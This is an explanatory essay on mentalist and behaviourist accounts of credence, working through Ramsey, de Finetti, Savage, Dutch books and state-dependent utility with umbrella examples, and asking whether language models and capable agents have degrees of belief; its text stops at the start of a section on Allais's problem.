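# Mentalist and behaviourist accounts of credence, and whether animals and machines can have degrees of belief

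## Degrees of belief and two accounts of what they are

A credence is a degree of belief. A woman who is 70% sure that it will rain has a credence of 0.7 in rain, and if she takes an umbrella, most people would say that her confidence is part of the reason. Philosophers, economists and statisticians use credences to describe how people reason and choose when they do not know what will happen, but they disagree about what the numbers stand for. Mentalists hold that a credence is a real psychological state that helps to cause what a person does. Behaviourists hold that it is a formal construct that a theorist derives from a person's choices to summarise them. The disagreement extends beyond people, because researchers also attribute credences to animals, firms and language models, the programs behind chatbots. Whether a language model can be 70% sure of anything depends partly on which account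 is correct.

A mentalist would explain the woman's decision to take an umbrella by her mental states. She saw a grey sky, or read a forecast, and became fairly confident that it would rain. She also minded getting wet more than carrying an umbrella. Together, those two states led her to pick it up. On this view, she would have been just as confident of rain if she had stayed at home all day and had nothing to decide.

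A behaviourist starts from what the woman does and would do. She takes the umbrella today, but she would leave it behind on a day with a better forecast. She would pay up to $70 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. If her choices over a wide range of such options are consistent in the right way, a theorist can describe her as if she gave rain a probability of 0.7 and weighed her options accordingly. Nothing more has to be true of her for the description to be correct. She may have arrived at her choices by habit, by calculation or by some process unknown to psychologists.

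### Credence, preference and utility

People believe propositions, either outright or to a degree. A proposition is true or false independently of the words that express it. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006). The encyclopedia's entry *Formal Representations of Belief* explains that formal work often identifies a proposition with the set of possible situations in which it is true. The proposition that it will rain this afternoon is then the set of possible situations in which some rain falls this afternoon.

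Probability theory sets out how credences in different propositions ought to fit together. Suppose exactly one of three possibilities will come about: heavy rain, light rain or a dry afternoon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* states the axioms for such cases as three rules. No possibility gets a credence below 0, the credences in all the possibilities add up to 1, and the credence in any proposition equals the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. The woman with the umbrella might give heavy rain 0.2, light rain 0.5 and a dry afternoon 0.3, which makes her credence in rain 0.7. Credences that obey the rules are coherent. If she were 0.7 sure of rain and 0.5 sure of a dry afternoon, her credences would be incoherent.

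Coherence concerns only how credences fit together, so a person can have coherent credences and still be wrong about the weather all year. Calibration is a match between credences and how often events occur. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for the other probabilities she gives.

Preferences and utilities connect credences with choices. A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another, and mentalists and behaviourists disagree about whether that ranking is a mental state or only a pattern of choice. A utility is a number that represents how much the agent values an outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also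 uses an umbrella example, and its utilities give the following sums for someone who is 70% sure of rain.

| | Rain (0.7) | No rain (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and unencumbered: 10 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3 |

According to expected utility theory, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility, so she should take the umbrella. With these utilities, the two options have equal expected utility when her credence in rain is 0.5, and leaving the umbrella at home is better only if her credence is lower.

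A person's choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps in utility between outcomes, as well as on the order in which the person ranks them. Suppose two men are both 60% sure of rain and rank the outcomes in the same order. The first has the utilities in the table, so taking the umbrella is worth 5 to him and leaving it is worth 4, and he takes it. The second has the encyclopedia's alternative utilities: 4 for being dry but encumbered, 2 for being wet and 8 for being dry and unencumbered. Taking the umbrella is worth 4 to him and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so he leaves it. Doubling all of a person's utilities, or adding 100 to each, changes no choice because the relative sizes of the gaps stay the same. Someone who knew only what the two men chose might easily conclude that the second was less sure of rain.

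### What mentalists and behaviourists hold

Mentalism is the view that a credence is a state of the agent, distinct from any choice the agent makes, and that this state works together with the agent's desires to cause choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare such states to electrons, which nobody observes directly but physicists take to be real. This form of mentalism does not reduce the mind to the brain. Some neuroeconomists hope that facts about brain processes will replace explanations in terms of belief and preference. Dietrich and List reject this hope because they regard the mind as a higher level of description with its own explanations.

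On the behaviourist account, which Thoma (2021) defends in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, preferring one outcome to another is, roughly, choosing it, or being disposed to choose it, when both are on offer. Preferences therefore re-describe choices, and probabilities and utilities re-describe preferences. This second re-description depends on a representation theorem, a proof that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, a theorist can describe the agent as maximising expected utility. Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage did the founding work on recovering probabilities from preferences and bets.

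Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that economists typically favour behaviourism and philosophers typically favour mentalism. According to Thoma, the modern motive for behaviourism is to have a theory that applies widely, and it has little to do with doubts about whether minds exist. People choose sometimes after long deliberation and sometimes from habit or impulse, and researchers have successfully applied decision theory to rats, pigeons and non-human primates, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. A theory that makes no claims about what causes choices covers all these cases with the same mathematics.

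Thoma makes one concession to the mentalist, which is that the theorist has to describe the options in a way that agrees with what the agent believes or perceives about them. A man who reaches for a mug of tea, thinking that it holds coffee, has not shown a preference for tea. If the theorist records one, the man's choices will look inconsistent once he finds out what is in the mug. Thoma regards the concession as small, since it brings in no desires and leaves preference as a pattern of choice.

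The two accounts disagree most about agents who choose inconsistently. Suppose the woman buys the ticket on rain at $60, then a minute later, having learned nothing new, refuses the same ticket at $40, and goes on like this all day. A mentalist can say that she is 70% sure of rain and is choosing badly, while a behaviourist may have to say that she has no credence in rain. Thoma concludes in *Decision Theory*, a survey of the field, that if probabilities and utilities are only a way of representing preferences, then an agent whose preferences break the axioms has neither. Someone who takes them to be psychological quantities can still ask what that agent's probabilities and utilities are. This matters for animals and machines, whose choices are often less orderly than the theorems require.

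### Evidence for credences and what credences are

Arguments about credence often run together two claims that Dietrich and List separate. The first is that an agent's choices are the only evidence for what the agent believes or prefers. The second is that there is nothing to beliefs and preferences beyond those choices. Economists call both claims "revealed preference", and it is easy to slide from the first to the second. If a theorist can observe only choices, it may seem that talk of credences can only be talk of choices.

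An economist could use only choices as evidence and still hold that they are evidence of something else, just as archaeologists study pots, tools and the remains of buildings to develop theories about how people lived. Dietrich and List observe that the phrase "revealed preference" itself suggests this, since behaviour that reveals a preference is evidence of something other than behaviour. The claim that only behaviour can be observed does not show that only behaviour exists, unless we also assume that what nobody can observe does not exist. Few people would accept that assumption about electrons.

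Since the two questions are separate, there are four positions.

| | Credences only summarise choices | Credences are real states that help to cause choices |
|---|---|---|
| **Only choices are evidence** | Radical behaviourism. The woman's 0.7 is a summary of what she would choose, and nothing but her choices bears on it. | Mentalism with a narrow evidence base. Her 0.7 is a state of mind, which a theorist can infer only from her choices. |
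| **Other things are evidence too** | Behaviourism with a wide evidence base. What she says about the weather matters only as a guide to what she would choose. | Mentalism with a wide evidence base. Her choices, her words and measurements of her brain can all bear on what state she is in. |

Dietrich and List belong in the bottom right-hand cell. They see no principled reason to exclude verbal reports or physiological data, and they note that sciences regularly find ways of observing what earlier generations could not. In the top left they place the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who called in 2008 for a "mindless economics". The top right-hand cell is the important one for keeping the claims apart. An economist might stay there simply because economists study choices, and leave the rest to psychologists. The bottom left is unusual but consistent. A theorist could ask people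 how sure they are because asking is cheaper than offering them hundreds of bets, much as a pollster asks about voting intentions to predict votes.

The link between credence and betting is ambiguous in the same way. Plausibly, a person with a credence of 0.7 in rain will pay up to $70 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. *Bayesian Epistemology* points out that one can read such a principle as part of the definition of credence or as a norm that constrains both credences and bets. On the first reading, having the credence and being willing to pay that price are the same fact, while on the second they are different facts, and a person can violate the norm by having one without the other.

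### Positions between the two

Functionalism holds that what makes a state a mental state of a given kind is the role it plays, whatever it consists of. On this view, a belief is any state that represents how things are in the right way, and a preference is any state that moves the agent to act in the right way. Most of the mentalists relevant here are functionalists or close to it, including Dietrich and List, who argue that economists should accept mental states as real. Their argument needs only a weaker claim than functionalism, that playing the role is a sign of a mental state.

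Interpretationists, most famously Donald Davidson and David Lewis, hold that an agent has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour as rational. *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, an article critical of the argument for this view, describes the thought experiment behind it, in which an interpreter who knows all the physical facts works out from them alone what an agent believes, desires and means. Like behaviourism, the view starts from what an outsider could work out, but it holds that the agent really has the resulting beliefs. Primitivists decline to define credence in other terms. They regard choices, bets and reports as symptoms of credence, and hold that no list of symptoms amounts to a definition.

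These views differ on how much a believer's internal workings matter, and the encyclopedia's entry on belief illustrates this with an alien called Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. Nobody knows what is in his head, yet it seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. Philosophers who define belief by dispositions to behave accept that he does. Those who think that believing requires a stored representation with the right content will want to know more about what is in his head before they agree.

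A standard objection to the dispositional view is that no single belief has its own characteristic behaviour. In the umbrella example, believing that it will rain disposes a person to carry an umbrella only if she also thinks that umbrellas keep rain off and does not want to get wet. Decision theory partly answers this objection for the behaviourist, because its theorems derive credences and utilities together from a whole pattern of preferences rather than matching each one to a behaviour.

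### What a language model is

Functionalism leaves room for credences in things without brains, and the hardest current case is the language model. A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and computes which token is likely to come next. Tokens are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. The program gives every token in its vocabulary a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers, called its output probabilities, add up to 1. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) asks whether scientists are right to credit such systems with credences, and describes how the numbers are produced. The program is a neural network with a vast number of adjustable parameters. In training, an algorithm runs the network on a great deal of text and gradually changes the parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher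 probability. Developers usually then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions.

To produce text, the program picks one token at random, weighted by the output probabilities, a step called sampling. It then adds that token to the prompt and repeats the process. Asked who directed *Fight Club*, the program may pick "David" first and "Fincher" next. Because the picks are random, the same prompt can lead to different answers on different runs.

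A setting called temperature controls how evenly the network spreads probability over the possible next tokens. The network first computes a raw score for each token. If the score of token k is x_k and the temperature is T, the probability of token k is e^(x_k/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Suppose the prompt asks whether it will rain, "Yes" has a score of 1, "No" has a score of 0, and all other tokens are negligible. The probability of "Yes" is then about 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. The user can choose the temperature, and changing it does not change the raw scores. All three figures are probabilities that the next word is "Yes" and not, on the face of it, probabilities of rain.

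As a language model processes a text, it computes numbers called activations, layer by layer, between the prompt and the output. Researchers can record every activation, which makes the model's internal processing much easier to examine than a person's or a pigeon's. They can also train a probe, a small statistical model, to predict something from the activations alone, such as whether the sentence in the prompt is true.

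A mentalist asks whether such a system has an inner state that plays the role of a credence, meaning that it represents how likely something is, responds to evidence and combines with something like a desire to produce what the system does. A behaviourist asks whether the system's choices have the right pattern, and can ask the same about a pigeon or a firm without looking inside. But the behaviourist has to decide what counts as a choice, which is less obvious for a program that samples its words at random than for a woman standing in her hallway with an umbrella.

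## Theorems that derive probabilities from preferences

A behaviourist who describes the woman with the umbrella as 70% sure of rain needs a way to get that number from her choices alone. Frank Ramsey described a method in Cambridge in 1926, Bruno de Finetti independently developed his own in Italy by 1928, and Leonard Savage published a much more complete theory in 1954.

Ramsey first considered measuring belief more directly. As Gillies recounts in *The subjective theory*, Ramsey allowed that some electrical instrument might conceivably do it, but nobody had one. He also rejected measuring a belief by how strong it feels, because people have almost no feelings about what they take for granted. Someone who cuts a slice of bread is very sure that it will not poison her, but feels nothing in particular. Ramsey instead took the degree of a belief to be, roughly, how far a person is prepared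 to act on it. Bets are useful for measuring this because they are actions that come with numbers. He thought them less artificial than they look, since anyone who goes to the station is in a sense betting that a train will run.

### De Finetti's prices

De Finetti's method uses a ticket that pays 1 if a proposition is true and nothing if it is false. A person's credence in the proposition is the sum of money that she values as much as the ticket. The woman with the umbrella values a ticket on rain at 0.70.

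People who know which side of the deal they will be on have a motive to misstate the price, naming a low one if they are buying and a high one if they are selling. In the procedure Gillies describes, the person therefore names a price before the experimenter decides whether to sell her tickets at that price or buy them from her. De Finetti had his students put prices on Italian football results. He invited the porter to join in, who knew more about football than anyone else and nearly always did best.

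Nothing so far requires a person's prices to be consistent with each other. Suppose a man will pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker can sell him both for 1.20, and he will lose 0.20 whatever the weather, because exactly one ticket pays out.

| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the two tickets | −1.20 | −1.20 |
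| Ticket on rain | +1 | 0 |
| Ticket on no rain | 0 | +1 |
| Result | −0.20 | −0.20 |

He loses 0.20 whatever the weather. A set of bets that are each acceptable at the man's own prices, but together guarantee him a loss, is a Dutch book. If he had valued each ticket at 0.40, the bookmaker would have bought both from him for 0.80, and he would have had to pay out 1.

A bookmaker can exploit other breaches of the probability axioms in a similar way. Suppose the man prices heavy rain at 0.2 and light rain at 0.5, but rain of either kind at only 0.6. The bookmaker sells him the first two tickets for 0.7 in total and buys the third from him for 0.6. If it rains, he collects 1 on one of his tickets and pays out 1 on the ticket he sold. If it stays dry, no ticket pays, so he loses 0.1 either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct such bets for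 a breach of each axiom. It also reports a converse theorem, which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955. Roughly, no set of bets at coherent prices guarantees a loss.

Philosophers disagree about what the sure loss proves. The man can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. A foolish bookmaker who took the opposite side of every bet would give him a sure gain of 0.20, so the possibility of a sure loss is a weak reason to change his prices. An incoherent price can also seem more sensible than a coherent one. Any price below 1 for a ticket on a logical truth exposes the seller to a sure loss, but someone who has no idea whether a complicated formula is a logical truth seems more reasonable in pricing the ticket at 0.5 than at 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such cases suggest a rational person's betting prices can differ from their credences.

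De Finetti's method gives numbers even for people whose prices are incoherent. The man in the first example has two definite prices, so a behaviourist who identifies credences with prices can say that his two credences are both 0.6 and that they are incoherent. Researchers have looked for the same kind of incoherence in language models.

The price someone will pay for a bet is a good guide to their credence only if they value money in proportion to its amount and have no other reason to care whether the proposition is true. A man with £500 in savings might refuse to stake all of it on tomorrow's weather at any price near his credence. Small stakes avoid this problem, but Ramsey objected that people cannot be bothered with trifles. Someone planning an outdoor wedding might also bet on rain as insurance, and pay more than her credence justifies.

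De Finetti came to share some of these worries, and also feared that people would try to outwit the bookmaker instead of revealing their opinions. Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* describes how de Finetti switched to a method without a bookmaker, a variant of what forecasters call the Brier score. In its simplest form, the forecaster announces a number q and receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it does not. If her credence in rain is 0.7, announcing 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while announcing 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Her expected penalty is lowest when she announces her actual credence.

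Berkovitz takes this switch as evidence that de Finetti was not a behaviourist. If bets defined credence, they could not mismeasure it, and a new method of measurement would mean a new definition. De Finetti described probabilities as opinions that nobody can observe directly and that decisions allow us to test. But he also wrote of a value which "by definition" is a person's probability. Suppes, in *Some philosophical reflections on de Finetti's thought*, calls him the major figure in the foundations of probability most committed to pragmatism and operationalism. Operationalism is the view that a concept gets its meaning from a procedure for measuring it. Berkovitz has the better case for the later work, because de Finetti's worry that bets could misstate a person's credence makes sense only if credence is distinct from betting.

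### Ramsey's gambles

Ramsey wanted to measure belief without relying on money, so he had to measure how much people value things in general. This looks circular, because we need to know how much a person values the prizes to infer her credences from her gambles, but we seem to need her credences to find out how much she values the prizes.

Ramsey escaped the circle by starting with what he called an ethically neutral proposition, one that the agent does not care about for its own sake. A plausible example is that a certain coin lands heads. Suppose Anna would rather spend the weekend in Paris than at home, but is indifferent between "Paris if heads, home if tails" and "home if heads, Paris if tails". She would prefer the first gamble if she thought heads more likely, and the second if she thought tails more likely. Her credence in heads is therefore one half, and we can work this out without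 knowing how much more she likes Paris than home.

The coin then provides a scale of utility. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so let home have a utility of 0 and Paris 100. If Anna is indifferent between Brighton for certain and "Paris if heads, home if tails", Brighton is halfway between the two and has a utility of 50. If she is also indifferent between Edinburgh for certain and "Paris if heads, Brighton if tails", Edinburgh has a utility of 75. MacBride and Marion (2019), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, give the general algebra. Indifference between "w if heads, z if tails" and "x if heads, y if tails" means that

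0.5 u(w) + 0.5 u(z) = 0.5 u(x) + 0.5 u(y).

Cancelling the halves and rearranging gives u(w) − u(x) = u(y) − u(z), so each indifference of this kind identifies two equal intervals on the scale.

Credences come last in the procedure, as Bradley explains in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*. Take any proposition p and two outcomes b and c that Anna does not value equally. Find an outcome a such that she is indifferent between a for certain and "b if p, c if not". If she maximises expected utility, and values each outcome the same whether or not p is true, then

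u(a) = cr(p) × u(b) + (1 − cr(p)) × u(c),

where cr(p) is her credence in p. Solving for the credence gives

cr(p) = (u(a) − u(c)) / (u(b) − u(c)).

Suppose Anna is indifferent between Edinburgh for certain and "Paris if it rains in Lisbon tomorrow, home if not". Her credence in rain in Lisbon is then (75 − 0) / (100 − 0) = 0.75. If we had given home a utility of 20 and Paris 220, Edinburgh would have had a utility of 170, and her credence would still have been (170 − 20) / (220 − 20) = 0.75.

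In 1926 Ramsey called the degree of a belief a causal property of that belief, which is close to mentalism. In a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gave up this psychological reading and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

### Savage's theorem

Savage derived probabilities and utilities together from conditions on an agent's preferences. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory: A Formal Philosophical Introduction*, credits Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* with the first rigorous derivation of this kind. The derivation uses states, outcomes and acts. A state settles every fact that affects how an act turns out. An outcome is whatever happens to the agent that matters to her. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. For example, taking an umbrella assigns "dry but encumbered"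 to both rain and no rain.

In plain words, Savage's main axioms are these:

- The agent can rank any two acts, possibly as equally good, and her ranking never goes round in a circle.
- If two acts have the same outcomes in some states, then what those shared outcomes are makes no difference to which act she prefers. This is the sure-thing principle.
- If she prefers one outcome to another, she still prefers it on the supposition that it is raining, or that any other event she takes seriously has occurred.
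- If she would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow, she would do so whatever the prize was.
- She is not indifferent between all outcomes.
- If she prefers one act to another, a theorist can divide the states into events so improbable that changing what either act brings in any one of them would not reverse her preference.

A further axiom deals with acts that have infinitely many possible outcomes. Of the axioms, the sure-thing principle has caused the most argument. Suppose one raffle ticket gets Anna a theatre seat if it rains, another gets her a cinema seat if it rains, and both get her a coffee if it stays dry. If she prefers the first ticket, the principle requires her to keep preferring it when the organisers replace the coffee with a cake on both tickets.

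Preferences between bets then put events in order of likelihood. If the woman with the umbrella would rather have $100 if it rains than $100 if her team wins, she counts rain as likelier than a win. We can get from this order to numbers by comparing rain with the results of coin tosses. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 different sequences. Suppose that she is indifferent between bets on any two of them. She prefers a bet on rain to a bet that one of 716 listed sequences will come up, but she prefers a bet on 717 sequences to a bet on rain. Her probability for rain is therefore between 716/1,024 and 717/1,024, or between 0.6992 and 0.7002. With more tosses we could narrow the range as far as we liked. The axioms do not refer to coins, but the last one on the list guarantees that there are enough small events for such comparisons.

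Savage proved that if an agent's preferences obey all the axioms, exactly one assignment of probabilities to events, combined with a utility function, represents her as maximising expected utility. The utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. This uniqueness depends on the assumption, which Bradley singles out as stringent, that an outcome has the same value in every state. Without it, different probabilities paired with different utilities fit the same preferences equally well.

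### What the axioms leave out and what they require

The axioms contain nothing about brains, consciousness or language, so for a behaviourist, anything whose ranking of acts satisfies them has probabilities. The same view implies that an agent with beliefs but no preferences, such as the indifferent Zen monk some philosophers imagine, has no probabilities.

But very few agents are likely to have a suitable ranking. The umbrella problem has two states and three outcomes, which makes 3² = 9 acts, though the woman is choosing between only two. One of the other seven keeps her dry and unencumbered in the rain and gets her wet on a dry day. With 20 states and 10 outcomes there are 10²⁰ acts, and Savage's last axiom requires infinitely many states. Many of the acts are also impossible. Savage wanted an outcome to include everything that might happen to the person, so a walk in the sunshine is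 one outcome. The woman therefore has to rank an act that gives her a walk in the sunshine while it is raining.

Real people use much coarser descriptions, which Savage called small worlds. Thoma gives the example of someone deciding whether to spend a year on a boat. At first she considers only whether the boat is seaworthy. But she also cares how much money she will have, so by Savage's standard the problem needs different states for different amounts of money, and for everything else that matters to her. Gillies finds Ramsey's version no more realistic. Ramsey supposed we could discover how a person ranks all possible courses of the world, which Gillies calls "pure fantasy" compared with a £1 bet on rain.

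Describing outcomes in great detail creates the opposite problem, because the axioms may no longer rule anything out. Suppose a man prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c. These preferences are circular, so they violate the first axiom. But a theorist could remove the circle by treating "a when the alternative was b" and "a when the alternative was c" as different outcomes. Thoma reports that John Broome's solution is to add a rule that it would be irrational to prefer one of these outcomes to the other. This keeps the axiom from being empty, but the theorist now needs a view about which differences it is reasonable to care about, and the man's choices do not provide one.

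People also break the axioms in simple problems. In a problem Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". This violates the sure-thing principle, because the second pair of bets differs from the first only in also paying out on yellow. No probabilities fit both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. A behaviourist who wants to say that these people have credences about the urn has to accept an approximate fit or adopt a different theory of choice.

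### Recovering a world model from a capable agent

An agent can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still be badly wrong about the weather. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that connects an agent's behaviour with the true probabilities of events. The theorem assumes only that the agent is good at reaching goals, not that it obeys Savage's axioms.

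Their agent is a policy, a function that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It acts in an environment with finitely many states, where the current state and the action determine the probability of each next state. A world model, in their sense, is an estimate of these probabilities. They assume the agent can observe the state completely, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the agent never chooses at random. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as getting to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is a number between 0 and 1.

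The proof works by giving the agent, in effect, a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a stiff door succeed 70% of the time, but we do not know this figure. We set it the goal of making 100 attempts and either succeeding at most k times or succeeding more than k times, and its first move must show which it is aiming for. A perfectly competent robot aims for the more likely outcome. When k is 50, it aims for more than 50 successes, and when k is 90, it aims for at most 90. If we raise k one step at a time, the robot switches goals at 70, so we can infer that each attempt has about a 0.7 chance of success. Repeating this for every state and action gives us the whole model.

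For a less than perfect agent, the point at which it changes sides is less precise. If the true probability is P, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When P is 0.7 and the agent always achieves at least 90% of the best possible chance of success, the error is at most about 0.07 at a depth of 101 and 0.007 at a depth of 10,001. The proof uses only a small part of the enormous set of goals. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the condition. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

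The theorem does not extend to agents with only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for goals about the very next state puts no limits on the probabilities, because the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) proves a version of the theorem for agents that randomise, provided their chance of success is always more than half the best possible, though the estimates are less accurate. He also extends the result to environments that the agent can observe only in part. Both extensions bring the theorem closer to covering programs like language models, which usually pick their words at random and see only some of what is relevant.

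Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently capable agent's policy determines an accurate model of its environment. They add that this does not show that the agent uses the model to plan, or settle what the agent knows. Since the policy depends on the agent's activations, they infer that the activations must encode the model as well. But "encode" here means only that someone could work out the model from the activations. A huge table listing the robot's action for every goal and history would have the same policy as the robot, so we could recover the same model from it, even though the table never estimates a probability. A mentalist looking for a state that helps to cause the robot's behaviour would need to know more about how the robot works.

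The recovered numbers are also different in kind from Savage's. Richens and colleagues point out that a theorist may be able to fit probabilities and utilities to an agent that acts purely at random, which would reveal nothing about what the agent had learned. Their theorem avoids this problem by assuming competence, which an observer can measure, but it therefore cannot detect mistaken beliefs. If the robot wrongly believed that the door opens 90% of the time, it would change sides at about 90, and would do so badly with k at 80 that it no longer counted as competent. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that recovers the agent's own model, assuming that the agent acts almost optimally according to that model. The variant could measure the beliefs of an agent already known to have them, but because it assumes that there is a model to recover, it cannot be used to establish whether a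 pigeon or a language model has one.

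## What choices leave undetermined, and what interpretation adds

Savage could derive a single set of probabilities because he assumed that an outcome is worth the same to an agent in every state. Many people do not fit this assumption. For example, a market trader sells nothing on wet days and then struggles to pay his rent, so an extra pound is worth three times as much to him in rain as in dry weather. He has read the forecast, and his credence in rain is 0.25. A ticket that pays £1 if it rains is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 to him, and a ticket that pays £1 if it stays dry is worth 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so he is indifferent between them. A librarian whose credence in rain is 0.5, and who values a pound equally in all weathers, is also indifferent between the tickets. A theorist who saw only their choices would assign both people a probability of 0.5 for rain.

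The trader and the librarian also name the same prices. Suppose someone's credence in rain is c, and money is worth k times as much to him when it rains as when it doesn't. If the stakes are small, the most he will pay for the £1 ticket is ck / (ck + 1 − c) pounds. For both men this comes to 50p. The same formula lets us fit almost any credence to the woman with the umbrella, who would pay $70 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. She might be 70% sure of rain and value money equally whether or not it rains. But she might also be 50% sure and value money 7/3 times as much in rain, or 10% sure and value it 21 times as much.

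Offering the trader more bets for money will not help, because his preferences obey all of Savage's axioms as long as money is the only prize. New evidence will not help either. Suppose both men see a barometer reading that is three times as likely before rain as before a dry day. The trader's credence rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and the librarian's from 0.5 to 0.75, and both now price the ticket at 75p.

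We could also change the prize to a seat at an indoor concert, which the trader values equally in any weather. He would rather bet on dry weather to win the seat, since he thinks it three times as likely as rain. From this we can tell that the weather affects how he values money relative to concerts, but not which of the two changes in value. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain, who values money equally in any weather and concerts a third as much in rain, would make the same choices.

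Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that the standard theorems cannot correctly represent agents whose utilities depend on the state, and that we are arguably such agents. If a theorist responded by treating "a pound in the rain" and "a pound on a dry day" as different outcomes, Savage's axioms would require the trader to rank an act that gives him "a pound in the rain" on a dry day. It would be much easier to ask him how likely he thinks rain is, but his answer would not help a behaviourist, because his choices are the same on either description.

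### Rescaling probabilities and utilities

The trader example is one instance of a general method, which Eriksson and Hájek report from the philosopher James Joyce. We can pick any non-zero number for each state, divide the state's probability by that number, and multiply every utility in that state by it. The numbers cancel, so each option keeps its expected utility. Here are three descriptions of the woman with the umbrella.

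| | Rain | No rain | Take the umbrella | Leave the umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 5 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| Divide by 1.4 and 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 3 = 5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3 |
| Divide by 7 and 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 35 + 0.1 × 15 = 5 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 30 = 3 |

The middle row describes someone with coherent credences who thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely and cares more about what happens to her in the rain. The numbers in the bottom row add up to only 0.2, so they are not probabilities.

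We can also leave the utilities alone and change the rule by which the agent chooses. Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that such representations fit a person's preferences just as well as probabilistic ones do. Meacham and Weisberg give an example in which each probability p is replaced by a degree of belief b = 1/(1 − p) − 2. The woman's degree of belief is then about 1.33 in rain and about −0.57 in dry weather. If she weighs each outcome by 1 − 1/(b + 2), which turns these numbers back into 0.7 and 0.3, she will choose exactly as before, even though her degrees of belief now violate every axiom of probability.

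Zynda concluded that all such representations describe the same state of mind, and that only what they have in common is real. On his view, the woman does think rain more likely than dry weather, but there is no fact about how much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg reply that we need these differences in degree to explain what people do. Someone choosing whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien will answer at once. She will take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one, presumably because her credences in those two claims are closer together.

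We may be able to keep the amounts and still treat the choice of numbers as a convention. Elliott (2020), in *Comparativism and the Measurement of Partial Belief*, compares credence with length. One plank is five times as long as another if it matches five copies of the other laid end to end. A scale on which the short plank measures 2 and the long one 2⁵ = 32 would describe the planks just as accurately, but we use the ordinary scale because adding is convenient. Similarly, someone equally confident of each face of a die is five times as confident of rolling two or more as of rolling a one, because "two or more" covers five faces. Elliott doubts that this approach can deal with common kinds of irrationality, but it answers the argument from Zynda's scales when the agent's comparisons are orderly enough.

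The approach does not help with the middle row of the table. Zynda's scales all rank propositions in the same order, but rain is more likely than dry weather in the top row and equally likely in the middle row, so the two rows differ by more than a change of units. A theorist might choose the top row because it is simpler, giving each outcome the same utility whatever the weather. For a mentalist, though, simplicity is a fallible guide, and the simplest description of the trader gives him twice the credence in rain that he actually has.

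A behaviourist can accept all this and reply that there is no further fact to get wrong. If credences only summarise choices, "0.25, with money worth triple in rain" and "0.5, with money worth the same in all weathers" summarise the same choices, and we may use whichever is more convenient. This reply is consistent, but a behaviourist who gives it must give up the claim that the trader thinks dry weather is more likely than rain. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) points out that the theorems don't show that the probabilities they yield are the agent's degrees of belief. He prefers to start with credences that aim at the truth and derive from them what the agent ought to prefer.

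### People who break the axioms

Ellsberg's urn is one of several problems in which people break Savage's axioms, and Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorems therefore fail to describe real people. In another such problem, from the economist Maurice Allais, a person chooses which option to play and then draws one of 100 lottery tickets at random.

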